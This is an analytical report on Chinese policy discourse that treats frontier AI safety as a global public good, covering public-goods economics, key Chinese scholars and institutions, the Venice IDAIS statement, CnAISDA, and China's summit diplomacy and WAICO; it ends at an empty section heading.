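# Frontier AI Safety as a Global Public Good in Chinese Policy Discourse

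## What does it mean to call AI safety a global public good?

Calling AI safety a global public good means claiming that when one country makes advanced AI systems safer, people in every country benefit, including those whose governments paid nothing towards it. Since 2024, some Chinese scholars, laboratory heads and diplomats have made this claim about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They conclude that no country can supply enough safety alone, so countries need to cooperate. In this debate, "AI safety" means measures against accidents, misuse and other serious harm from AI.

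The term "global public good" comes from economics, where it has a fairly strict meaning. Chinese diplomats use almost the same words more loosely.

### Public goods and free-riding

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) defines a good as non-excludable if keeping people from using it would be "prohibitively costly or impractical". A public good is both non-rival and non-excludable. The table compares public goods with the other three kinds, using international examples from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025).

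| | Outsiders can be shut out | Outsiders cannot be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| **One user's share reduces another's** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| **One user's share does not reduce another's** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

A small example shows why public goods tend to be underfunded. Suppose a programme of safety research costs 3 and its results are worth 2 to each of two states. The programme is worth funding because the total benefit is 4. But a state that pays for it alone loses 1, while a state that lets the other pay gains 2. Both states face the same incentives, so neither funds the research, although each would gain 0.5 if they split the cost. Enjoying a good that others pay for, without contributing, is called free-riding. Adding more beneficiaries does not solve the problem. With ten states the results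 are worth 20 in total, but no single state has a reason to spend 3.

If the results were instead worth 4 to one of the two states, that state would pay the whole cost for its own sake and the other would benefit anyway. The economist Mancur Olson called such a group a "privileged group". Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might supply some AI safety in this way, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests, but they add that uncoordinated moves by rivals could also speed up a race between them.

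A national government can overcome free-riding by making everyone pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes one way to do this with AI companies. If developers had to insure themselves through a mutual insurer that they owned together, they would in effect have to fund safety research together. No authority can make sovereign states pay in a similar way, so at the global level the free-rider problem is an argument for international agreements.

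Competition makes the problem worse than the example suggests, because safety measures can put a country or company behind its rivals as well as cost money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), countries may hesitate to adopt measures that slow their own AI development, particularly if they believe others are not adopting comparable ones. Companies have a similar reason to hesitate when the harm from their products falls on third parties. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, said in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026) that spending on capability brings private gains, while the gains from spending on safety are largely social.

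### Weakest links and best shots

The example above assumes that contributions add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods do not work that way. The level everyone enjoys equals the smallest contribution for a weakest-link good and the largest for a best-shot good. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates both with a city's defences. A wall of uneven height protects the city only as well as its lowest stretch, but if there are several walls and only the highest matters, one good wall is enough.

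If safety is a weakest-link good, two states whose efforts to prevent dangerous AI development measure 8 and 3 both get protection of 3. The first state's extra 5 units add no protection, so it would do better to use some of them to raise the other's effort. Free-riding is less tempting here, since a state that cuts its effort from 3 to 2 lowers its own protection too. But everyone could settle at a low level, because nobody gains by being the only one to do more. Varian shows that when the parties' costs differ, reliability also falls as their number grows, because each newcomer could be the new weakest link. His remedy is a standard of due care, with liability for whoever falls below it, which also gives the parties a common level to aim at.

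Suppose one laboratory publishes a reliable method for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. Every government can use it, and a second, less effective method adds nothing, so each is tempted to wait for somebody else to develop one. Hirshleifer found that undersupply is more severe for best-shot goods like this one than for goods whose supply is the sum of all contributions, and milder for weakest-link goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer's laboratory experiments, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, matched the predicted pattern of free-riding.

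AI safety includes all three kinds of public good. Blomquist and colleagues classify basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link goods, since unsafe development in any jurisdiction could endanger the rest, much as an undetected disease in one country spreads to others. Their best-shot examples are research breakthroughs, such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) and techniques for making models more robust. Shared standards for assessing safety depend on the sum of many contributions. They also need wide adoption, because developers might otherwise move to places with lighter rules.

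The argument for cooperation between the United States and China rests mostly on the weakest-link part of AI safety, which gives each country a reason to care about the other's precautions. The best-shot part needs one willing funder and a decision to publish, so a rival's agreement adds little.

### Three claims that share a phrase

The claim that AI safety is a public good is easily confused with two others.

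One claim is that AI itself should be a public good, meaning that poorer countries should be able to use and build the technology. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 AI researchers and policy specialists signed in September 2024, promotes AI as a "global public good" in roughly this sense. Today's leading models are closer to club goods, because a company can refuse a customer and a government can restrict exports. Making AI a public good is still a coherent aim, and open-source release, which lets anyone use, study and modify a system, is one way to pursue it. But anyone who can download a model can also try to remove its safeguards, so widening access to AI can conflict with supplying AI safety.

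The other claim is that China provides public goods to the world. This claim is about a state's conduct, and it is much older than the debate about frontier AI. Zhao (2017), in *China's Public Diplomacy for International Public Goods*, dates it to 2012 and writes that China's top leaders have argued since then that the country should provide such goods. The usual phrase is *guoji gonggong chanpin* (国际公共产品), "international public good". In diplomatic use, it often means something useful that one state provides to others, whether or not it meets economists' criteria for a public good. *Global Development Initiative* (2023), an article by a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, divides public goods into material, institutional and conceptual ones. Under this broad definition, a forum or a set of principles can count.

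Chinese scholars are familiar with the stricter theory. In *Global Public Goods and The Role of Emerging Power*, Liu discusses free-riding (搭便车, literally "catching a lift") and argues that the literature emphasises the public-spirited side of these goods and neglects the strategy of the states that supply them. He says leading states expect and plan for free-riding, and cites China's invitation to its neighbours to ride along as a recent case. He recommends analysing such offerings as "impure" public goods, a useful caution when any state presents something it supplies as a benefit to the world.

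The Chinese word for safety is also ambiguous. *Anquan* (安全) covers both safety from accidents and security against attacks or threats to the state. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the same word appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, and that balancing development with *anquan* is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. The term was already in use in Chinese AI policy by 2018, when the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, published a framework for AI security. Today's international AI safety community had not yet taken shape.

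The claim that AI *anquan* is a global public good is plausible if *anquan* means safety, but doubtful if it means security. Americans also benefit when a Chinese laboratory prevents a runaway system from causing a catastrophe, but not when a Chinese ministry hardens its networks against American intelligence agencies. A translator who renders *anquan* as "safety" has already chosen the first meaning.

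### Western uses before 2024

The idea originated outside China. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that reductions in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or comparable ruin, "are global public goods" that markets may therefore undersupply (quoted in the online discussion *x risks are a tragedies of the commons*). *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treated safety as a collective action problem among companies, since each wants the whole industry to be careful but fears falling behind if it is careful alone.

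*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to hold training data, states outright that "The safety of AI systems is a public good" and applies both tests. It argues that safety is non-excludable because people do not have to pay to benefit when a system operates safely, and non-rival because any number of people can benefit. Developers therefore have a reason to leave the costly work of collecting safety-related training data to others, so the paper proposes that the trust collect and publish the data.

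Later that year, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied the point internationally, though only in a footnote: "Being a public good, AI safety may be underfunded by default". Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI co-wrote the paper, as did the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also took part in the dialogues whose Venice statement of September 2024 called AI safety a global public good. The paper suggested an AI Safety Project modelled on large scientific collaborations such as the particle-physics laboratory CERN. Members would contribute computing power, engineers and access to models. The paper acknowledged that the project might not work, because companies might not hand over their most valuable models and the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that build frontier systems.

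### Does AI safety pass the tests?

The March 2025 paper by Blomquist and colleagues is the fullest attempt to answer this question. Its sixteen authors come from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and several other institutions, and include two people from Concordia AI, a safety organisation with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Jing Zhao of Tsinghua University and Kai Jia of Shanghai Jiao Tong University are also authors, and both worked on a 2024 Chinese report on the subject. The paper includes a disclaimer that not every author endorses every point.

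Their answer is a qualified yes. They separate the outcome, a world in which AI systems are safe, from the tools that bring it about, and they find public goods at three layers:

- **Technical.** Safe and reliable systems resemble clean air, except that people have to build and maintain them. Testing tools and safety protocols lose nothing when others use them.
- **Knowledge.** Scientific understanding of AI risks gains value as more people contribute to it, but a few institutions and regions hold most of the expertise.
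- **Institutional.** Any country can copy a good procedure for responding to incidents. The trained staff who make it work are scarce, and one country's hiring can leave another short.

Much of what goes into AI safety, including computing power, research money and specialists, is rival and excludable, so it is not a public good. Safety itself fits the definition best when the danger is a catastrophe that would cross borders. Everyday protections, such as a filter that stops one company's chatbot from giving harmful advice, fit less well because they mostly help that company's customers.

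The paper also sets out three difficulties with the framing. One is that if safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build frontier systems may feel less responsible for it. The paper replies that rules can start locally and then spread, as they did in nuclear power and aviation, so that each level of government keeps clear duties. Economic theory offers a stronger reply, which is that a good can benefit everyone without everyone being equally responsible for providing it. In Varian's model, when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the efficient fine falls on whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost. For frontier AI, that will often be the developer. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led report with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, similarly gives "technologically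 leading developers" the responsibility for assessing the risks of frontier models.

A harder problem is that safety work can make systems more capable. Interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, may help engineers supervise the model and also help them build a stronger one. A government that fears its rival's AI more than it fears an accident will not want to share such findings. Blomquist and colleagues propose sharing what can be separated from capabilities, such as monitoring tools, test procedures and shutdown mechanisms, and passing sensitive results through trusted intermediaries or disclosing them selectively. But the boundary is unsettled even in their own account, which gives interpretability both as an example of entanglement with capabilities and as something that can be "credibly separated". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*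 (2026), the product of an international scientific meeting, lists certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where even competitors gain by working together. This narrower field is more credible for rivals to share than AI safety as a whole.

The remaining difficulty is that safety rules written elsewhere could slow poorer countries' access to a technology they need. Climate negotiations faced the same complaint and produced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer states carry heavier duties. Blomquist and colleagues want any global arrangement to include capacity building and knowledge transfer, and they do not think a promise of future abundance from safe AI can replace a say in the rules now. The World Internet Conference report also calls for responsibilities that vary with a country's level of development.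 It cites a United Nations count showing that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven recent AI governance initiatives. The weakest-link argument is uncomfortable for those states because it requires precautions everywhere, including in countries that had no say in choosing them and may lack the means to carry them out.

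## Who makes the argument in China, and how does it run?

The argument comes mainly from university scholars and laboratory heads, several of whom also advise the government or represent China at meetings abroad. They agree that the dangers of frontier AI are shared but differ on what the public good is, and some make the argument without using the phrase.

### The 2024 working report

In July 2024 several Chinese institutions released the *AI Safety as Global Public Goods Working Report* at the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Despite the title, the good it mainly describes is the capacity to govern AI, which countries can share without losing. Blomquist and colleagues compared the report with other international statements and found that it treats safety as one part of governance, alongside reliability and fairness. A later copy on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website has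 the file name "AI Governance as Global Public Commons".

In the same comparison, the report's recommendations are fairly general. Governments should learn from each other's policies and coordinate with companies and other groups, and governance should leave room for balanced development. According to the report, existing multilateral efforts play a significant role but could be improved.

Which public good a report chooses affects who has to supply it. Almost any state can add to the world's capacity to govern AI, for instance by sharing its rules or training another country's officials, but only the few countries with frontier developers can make frontier systems safe. A report that treats governing capacity as the good therefore puts less pressure on those developers, including China's own, and comes closer to the loose diplomatic sense of "public good".

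It is unclear who led the drafting of the report. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names Xue Lan of Tsinghua University as lead drafter. But Xue is not among the eight authors, starting with Wang, Jia and Zhao, whom Blomquist and colleagues list before "et al." in their citation of the report. Jia and Zhao co-wrote the Blomquist paper, so its citation deserves some weight. Xue may have directed the project without heading the author list, but the report is not reliable evidence of his personal views.

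### Xue Lan

Xue's own talks are a better guide. He is dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, heads its Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the advisory committee whose 2021 ethical norms required AI to stay under human control.

At WAIC in 2024 he argued that AI was developing far faster than regulators could adjust, and that "no single regulatory body can manage AI alone", according to SHINE's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024). At another forum that week, which Concordia AI (2024) hosted and summarised, he said geopolitical competition was making it harder to reconcile developing AI with governing it. He wanted more spending on safety research, self-regulation by industry and more contact between technical experts. He also wanted other countries to include China in global discussions,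 and promised that China would include them in its own initiatives.

Xue often combines this with the separate claim that AI itself should benefit everyone. In his speech at the conference's opening session, he cited an analysis finding that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and he called on countries to work together to break down barriers.

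By July 2026 he was talking more about catastrophe. In an interview with the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he sorted the risks into misuse, loss of control and disruption of society. Loss of control worried him most. He described a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it might become. He agreed that the world must avoid reaching that stage and said humanity must keep ultimate control.

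The interviewer, rather than Xue, used the phrase "global public goods", and she meant that China provides such goods to the world. Xue replied that China was "also leading through action". He came closer to the economists' idea when he compared data with oil. A tonne of oil is gone once someone burns it, he said, whereas everyone can use the same data at once. Economists call this property non-rivalry, but Xue was describing data rather than safety.

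He said that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build the largest models, and that there was little reason to expect more from the United States on governance at present, which made China's leadership "all the more important". Chinese leadership can produce rules, research and help for poorer countries, but it cannot make American systems safe. If he is right about who can build frontier AI, the United States is China's most important partner, even though he expects little from it.

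### Zhou Bowen and the 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, approaches the subject as an engineer. In his WAIC speech of July 2024, he showed a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. He said AI was "limping" (跛脚) because capability was rising exponentially, while safety techniques such as guardrails and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) remained scattered and came too late in development. Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024) reported the speech for a Shanghai newspaper in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both 'smart' and trustworthy").

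His remedy is the "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should rise together, roughly along the diagonal of a graph of safety against capability. A system below the line is more capable than it is safe. Development may leave the line briefly but should not stay below it for long. It should not stay above it either, because too much caution would hold back progress and industrial use. Chinese policy asks for development and *anquan* together, so this idea fits it more easily than a demand that safety always come first.

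Wang Yingchun, who works on governance at the laboratory, described the aim as a ratio of about 1:1. That is hard to take literally because capability and safety have no common unit. Stretching either axis changes the angle, so a developer could meet the standard by choosing a convenient scale. The principle works best as a warning against a widening gap between capability and safety. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which Wang and Zhou co-wrote, turned the speech into a research roadmap, and the laboratory has since used the principle to guide its own risk assessments.

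Zhou proposed a "causal ladder" to close the gap, named in honour of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. On the lowest rung, developers train a model to follow human preferences. On the next, they intervene in the system to find out what causes its behaviour. A model on the top rung can examine the likely effects of its own actions, including what would have happened if it had acted differently. Zhou said in 2024 that the field was mostly on the lowest rung, with some attempts at the next.

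Zhou's explanation of why safety lags behind capability links his argument to the public-good claim. He said safety gets less talent, less computing power and much less commercial drive than capability does. This fits the free-rider explanation but does not prove it, since a company that doubted the risks would also underspend on safety. Zhou also called for countries to collaborate on safety and share technology, though one laboratory could carry out much of his programme alone. If it published the results, they would be a best-shot good.

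It is unclear whether Zhou himself has called AI safety a global public good. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) reported that Chinese and foreign experts at WAIC 2024 had agreed that AI security was "a global public welfare issue", but did not attribute those words to him. The phrase does not appear in Gao and colleagues' account of his speech either. The same Xinhua article describes the laboratory's work as an "AI security public product", citing evaluations of nearly a hundred models and training for more than 200 Shanghai companies. These services are useful, but most of their direct benefit is local.

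Zhou repeated his main complaint in 2026, writing in the official magazine of China's internet regulator that companies build models first and add guardrails later, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026).

### The Venice statement

Chinese scientists' clearest use of the phrase "global public good" is in a text they signed with Western colleagues, from the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. The conveners included Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* lists other participants and signatories from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, as well as Anthropic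 and Singapore's AI safety institute.

Gardels quotes the statement at length in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. It warns that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and says the global nature of these risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". The Chinese version, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), uses the term *quanqiu gonggong chanpin* (全球公共产品). Diplomats usually use the same phrase with "international" instead of "global", but here the good is safety itself, and nobody presents it as a gift from one state to others.

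The signatories made three proposals. They wanted emergency preparedness agreements, with an international body to bring national safety authorities together. The body would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration and "tripwires" that signal danger. Later it might enforce standards by making market access depend on compliance.

They also proposed a safety assurance framework that would require developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, such as copying themselves autonomously or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. Developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the chance of harm is low. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further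 training or release, and monitoring would continue after release.

The remaining proposal was for independent funds for safety and verification research, which should eventually reach a third of AI research and development spending. Some of the money would pay for ways to check a developer's or a state's claims without exposing its secrets, such as audits or mechanisms built into AI chips. Two months earlier, at WAIC, Zhang had suggested that a tenth of research and development effort go to safety.

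Minimum measures and red lines address the weakest-link part of AI safety, and research funds address the best-shot part. However, the statement doesn't bind any government, and its signatories had already chosen to attend a meeting about AI risk.

### CnAISDA and Fu Ying

Chinese scholars who wanted official talks needed an institution to represent China in them. MERICS's *Profile* of the Shanghai AI Laboratory notes that China was absent when AI safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union first met as a network in November 2024. At least two groups, in Beijing and Shanghai, seemed to be competing to become China's AI safety institute.

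The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which combines existing institutions, made its public debut in February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues describe it as a network whose main function is to represent China abroad. Members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry, is a more surprising member because it has little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or advocate for development in a group otherwise concerned with safety.

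CnAISDA lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. Some CnAISDA members test models, but the association does not.

Its tie to the state is also unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who leads a security studies centre at Tsinghua, wrote that it was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not identify which part of the government provided the support. They mention the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, as a possibility. The name also depends on the audience. Unlike the English name, the Chinese one puts "development" before "safety" and calls the body a "network"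 (*wangluo*, 网络) rather than an "association".

The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris has six points:

1. A global framework with the United Nations at its centre and an active role for AI safety institutes, able to curb the spread of dangerous models.
2. Joint action against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime.
3. Scientific consensus on risks and red lines, with early warning of systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.
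4. Information-sharing between research institutions, companies and governments on standards and regulation.
5. International research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks.
6. Help for developing countries in building the capacity to govern AI.

None of the points calls AI safety a public good, in English or in Chinese. The omission stands out because the document otherwise resembles the Venice statement. Its Chinese preamble closely follows a Venice sentence about the international community's positive steps despite geopolitical tension, and both texts call for scientific consensus on red lines. CnAISDA's English version also calls for early-warning "thresholds", as the Venice statement does, while its Chinese version calls only for warning, which is less definite.

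Fu represented the association in public, although its website does not mention her. She presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes at a side event in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*. She conceded that "few can see much promise" in scientific collaboration while geopolitical tensions last, but urged the leading AI powers to make room for work on catastrophic risks. She also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She argued that such models may be easier to misuse, but that their transparency helps people find problems. Fu and Bengio both support cooperation but differ widely on what safety requires. China has a commercial interest in Fu's position, since many of the leading open-source developers are Chinese.

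### From shared danger to cooperation between rivals

Together, these speeches and statements amount to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A serious accident with frontier AI, or serious misuse of it, could harm people in every country.
2. No state can protect itself alone, because it does not control what laboratories elsewhere build.
3. Without cooperation, companies and states will put too little into safety.
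4. Rivals must therefore cooperate on safety, and China must be included.

The premises are reasonable for catastrophic risks, and it follows from them that China should be included, since a frontier safety agreement without one of the two leading developers would leave a large gap. But the same reasoning requires precautions inside Chinese laboratories, which taking part in international meetings does not ensure. It also supports including China only in safety arrangements, and does not settle whether China should be able to buy advanced chips.

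The argument is weak where it moves from a shared interest to cooperation between rivals. According to the headline of Fu's article, cooperation "must transcend geopolitical interference", but a state that wants a safe world can still prefer to be ahead of its rivals in an unsafe one.

In a simple model, the step depends on how much a lead is worth and how likely each state thinks the other is to be careful. Suppose the United States and China each get a benefit of 4 if both are careful. If either cuts corners, the danger reaches both and the benefit falls to 1 each. A state that cuts corners alone also gains a lead worth L, and its careful rival loses L. If both cut corners, neither gains a lead. Let p be the probability that one state assigns to the other being careful. On average, that state gets 1 + 3p − L + pL from being careful and 1 + pL from cutting corners, so being careful is the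 better choice only if 3p is greater than L.

The Chinese argument is right that both states do better when both are careful, since each then gets 4 instead of 1. But if the lead is worth 1, a state does better by being careful only if its rival is more than one-third likely to be careful too. If the lead is worth 2.4, that threshold rises to 80%, and if it is worth 3 or more, no amount of trust is enough. Many officials in both countries talk about AI as though the lead were worth a great deal.

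The best reply is that rivals can cooperate while remaining rivals if they can raise p or lower L. Verification raises p because a state that can check its rival's conduct does not have to trust its promises. Penalties for non-compliance lower the value of cutting corners, and so does limiting an agreement to precautions that give nobody much of a lead. Fu's request for a protected area of work on catastrophic risks is closer to this approach than her headline was. Gardels points to the Cold War, when scientists from both blocs met at the Pugwash conferences and helped prepare the way for the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, even though the United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies.

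The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because the Venice signatories were asking for money to develop verification methods for AI, which suggests adequate ones did not yet exist. At Concordia AI's 2024 forum, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed a more modest route he called "safety in parallel". American and Chinese experts would compare good practice without waiting for their leaders to agree, and a high-level agreement might follow. This could work well for precautions that require little sacrifice, such as better tests, which each country has its own reasons to adopt. It is less likely to persuade either government to hold back a powerful system while the other might be about to release one.

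## How has the Chinese government used the idea at summits and in its own proposals?

The Chinese government describes the risks of AI as a problem for every country, but it has mostly used the term "public good" for AI itself and for things China provides. Its officials come close to the scholars' claim that safety is the public good, but they don't apply the term to safety. They also put more stress than the scholars do on the condition that no country should use safety as a reason to deny others the technology.

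### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later, China sent it to the United Nations Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

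The ministry's English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) does not use the phrase "public good". The nearest wording describes AI governance as "a common task faced by all countries in the world". This presents the problem as shared, as the public-good argument does, but the text doesn't explain why countries might do too little about it.

China proposed testing and assessing AI systems based on their level of risk, with stricter management for riskier systems. It said developers should make AI more explainable and predictable and ensure that it "always remains under human control". China also supported discussions within the United Nations framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI.

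The provisions on access are at least as prominent. China wanted every country to have the same right to build and use AI, regardless of its power or political system, and called for open-source release of the technology. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. These objections were fairly clearly aimed at the United States, which had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a year earlier.

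These provisions imply that AI itself should be a public good, though they don't use the phrase. They are also hard to reconcile with the safety provisions. Under the Initiative, people should be able to review, monitor and trace AI, but a developer who releases a powerful model for anyone to download can no longer monitor or recall the copies. A government could resolve this by keeping the riskiest models closed and opening the rest, which would suit a system based on risk levels, but the Initiative doesn't make that distinction.

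The English version mostly uses "security" where a Western text would use "safety", for instance when it asks countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either. The passages on human control are about safety in the narrow sense, while those on sovereignty and interference in other countries' internal affairs are about the security of states.

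### From Bletchley to Paris

Two weeks after the Initiative, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that many of its risks are international and best addressed together. They also agreed that developers of the most powerful systems have an especially strong responsibility for safety. The declaration contains nearly all of the public-good argument, and it places more responsibility on developers than China's own proposals usually do. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology who represented China, repeated in his speech that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI.

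China's main diplomatic success on AI in 2024 was a UN resolution on widening access to the technology. The General Assembly adopted the Chinese-sponsored resolution by consensus on 1 July. It promotes international cooperation in building AI capacity, meaning the skills, infrastructure and institutions that poorer countries need to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. Rivals could agree on it easily because it included no restraints on their own laboratories.

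Three days later, at the World AI Conference, China issued the Shanghai Declaration, which has separate sections on promoting AI development, maintaining AI safety and building a system of governance. It gives the United Nations the main role in governance. The scholars' working report on AI safety as a global public good came out at the same conference, but the declaration places safety alongside development instead of making it the organising idea.

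Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing struck the same balance at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which he attended as Xi's special representative. He said China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share the achievements of AI. The offer to share achievements again concerns the technology. China signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain did not. The more specific language about red lines and catastrophic risks came from CnAISDA, an association of research institutions that presented itself at a side event, and not from the vice-premier.

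### AI becomes an "international public good"

On 25 April 2025, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI could be an international public good that benefits humanity. He also called for helping Global South countries build their technical capacity. In this account, the public good is AI itself, and China is one of the countries that will help spread it.

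Xi also told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, and he called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it safe, reliable and controllable. But he presented these mainly as tasks for China's own legal and regulatory system, along with self-reliance in areas such as advanced chips, even though he described AI in the same session as something for the world to share. The public-good argument for safety holds instead that domestic measures leave every country exposed to what happens abroad.

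At the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said AI should become an international public good and warned that it might otherwise become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He named the shortage of chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent as obstacles. On risk, he said societies still needed to agree on how to balance development with security. China's action plan for global AI governance, issued the same day, called for risk assessment and for countries to share information about threats. Li's main proposal, though, was a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Shanghai as its likely seat.

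On 1 November 2025, Xi told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in South Korea that he wanted AI to develop in a way that was beneficial, safe and fair. He also presented WAICO as a way to provide the international community with public goods in AI, through cooperation on development strategies, rules and technical standards. Shared standards for testing dangerous models would be a public good in the economist's sense, but Xi used the phrase more broadly, to include joint development strategies that may be useful to those who take part.

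China also endorsed the non-binding declaration of India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, as did the United States and dozens of other countries. The summit's emphasis on spreading the benefits of AI was close to China's own.

### Xi's 2026 speech and the founding of WAICO

Xi made his fullest statement on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference. "China is always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI", he said in his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). To support this claim that China is a provider, he cited the 2024 UN resolution, an action plan for capacity-building, an initiative on international cooperation in applying AI, and the proposal for WAICO. These are all texts or institutions, which fits the broad Chinese definition of public goods, and none is a safety technique or a restriction on Chinese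 developers.

He also made practical offers. China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, or about a thousand a year. It would set up AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-powered weather-warning system. A training place is rival and excludable, since one official's seat is not available to another. The weather system is closer to a club good because China can choose which countries get it, although a storm warning can benefit everyone in a country that receives it.

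Capacity-building can improve safety in the countries where it is weakest, for instance by teaching regulators to test models or respond to incidents. A course on using AI in agriculture would not do this, though it may be valuable for other reasons. The safety of frontier systems depends most on the few countries with frontier developers, and those countries are not the main recipients of Chinese training.

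The speech did contain a substantial passage on safety. Xi repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time addressed to all countries, and said AI must always stay under human control. He then added that "we should jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" and that countries should not place one country's security over that of others. The calls for monitoring and human control could support an international agreement on dangerous systems, but the language on national security would limit what other governments may do in the name of safety, and would presumably rule out American chip controls.

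Twenty-nine countries had signed the agreement establishing WAICO the day before, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the other founding members include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". That purpose could cover safety work, but Xinhua's description includes no power to inspect laboratories, test models or penalise members.

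In *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua called WAICO a step towards making AI "an international public good that benefits all". On the same day, Xi used the phrase for China's contributions rather than for AI itself, and neither he nor Xinhua used it for safety.

WAICO also differs from the Initiative China proposed in 2023, which supported discussions within the United Nations framework about a new institution. WAICO is independent of the UN, although its members commit themselves to the purposes of the UN Charter. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of the Initiative. He argued that every nation needs a say in AI governance. That is a strong case for including countries that have had little part in it, but an organisation with many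 members can still have little influence over how the most dangerous systems are built.

### Does rejecting a slowdown contradict the public-good claim?

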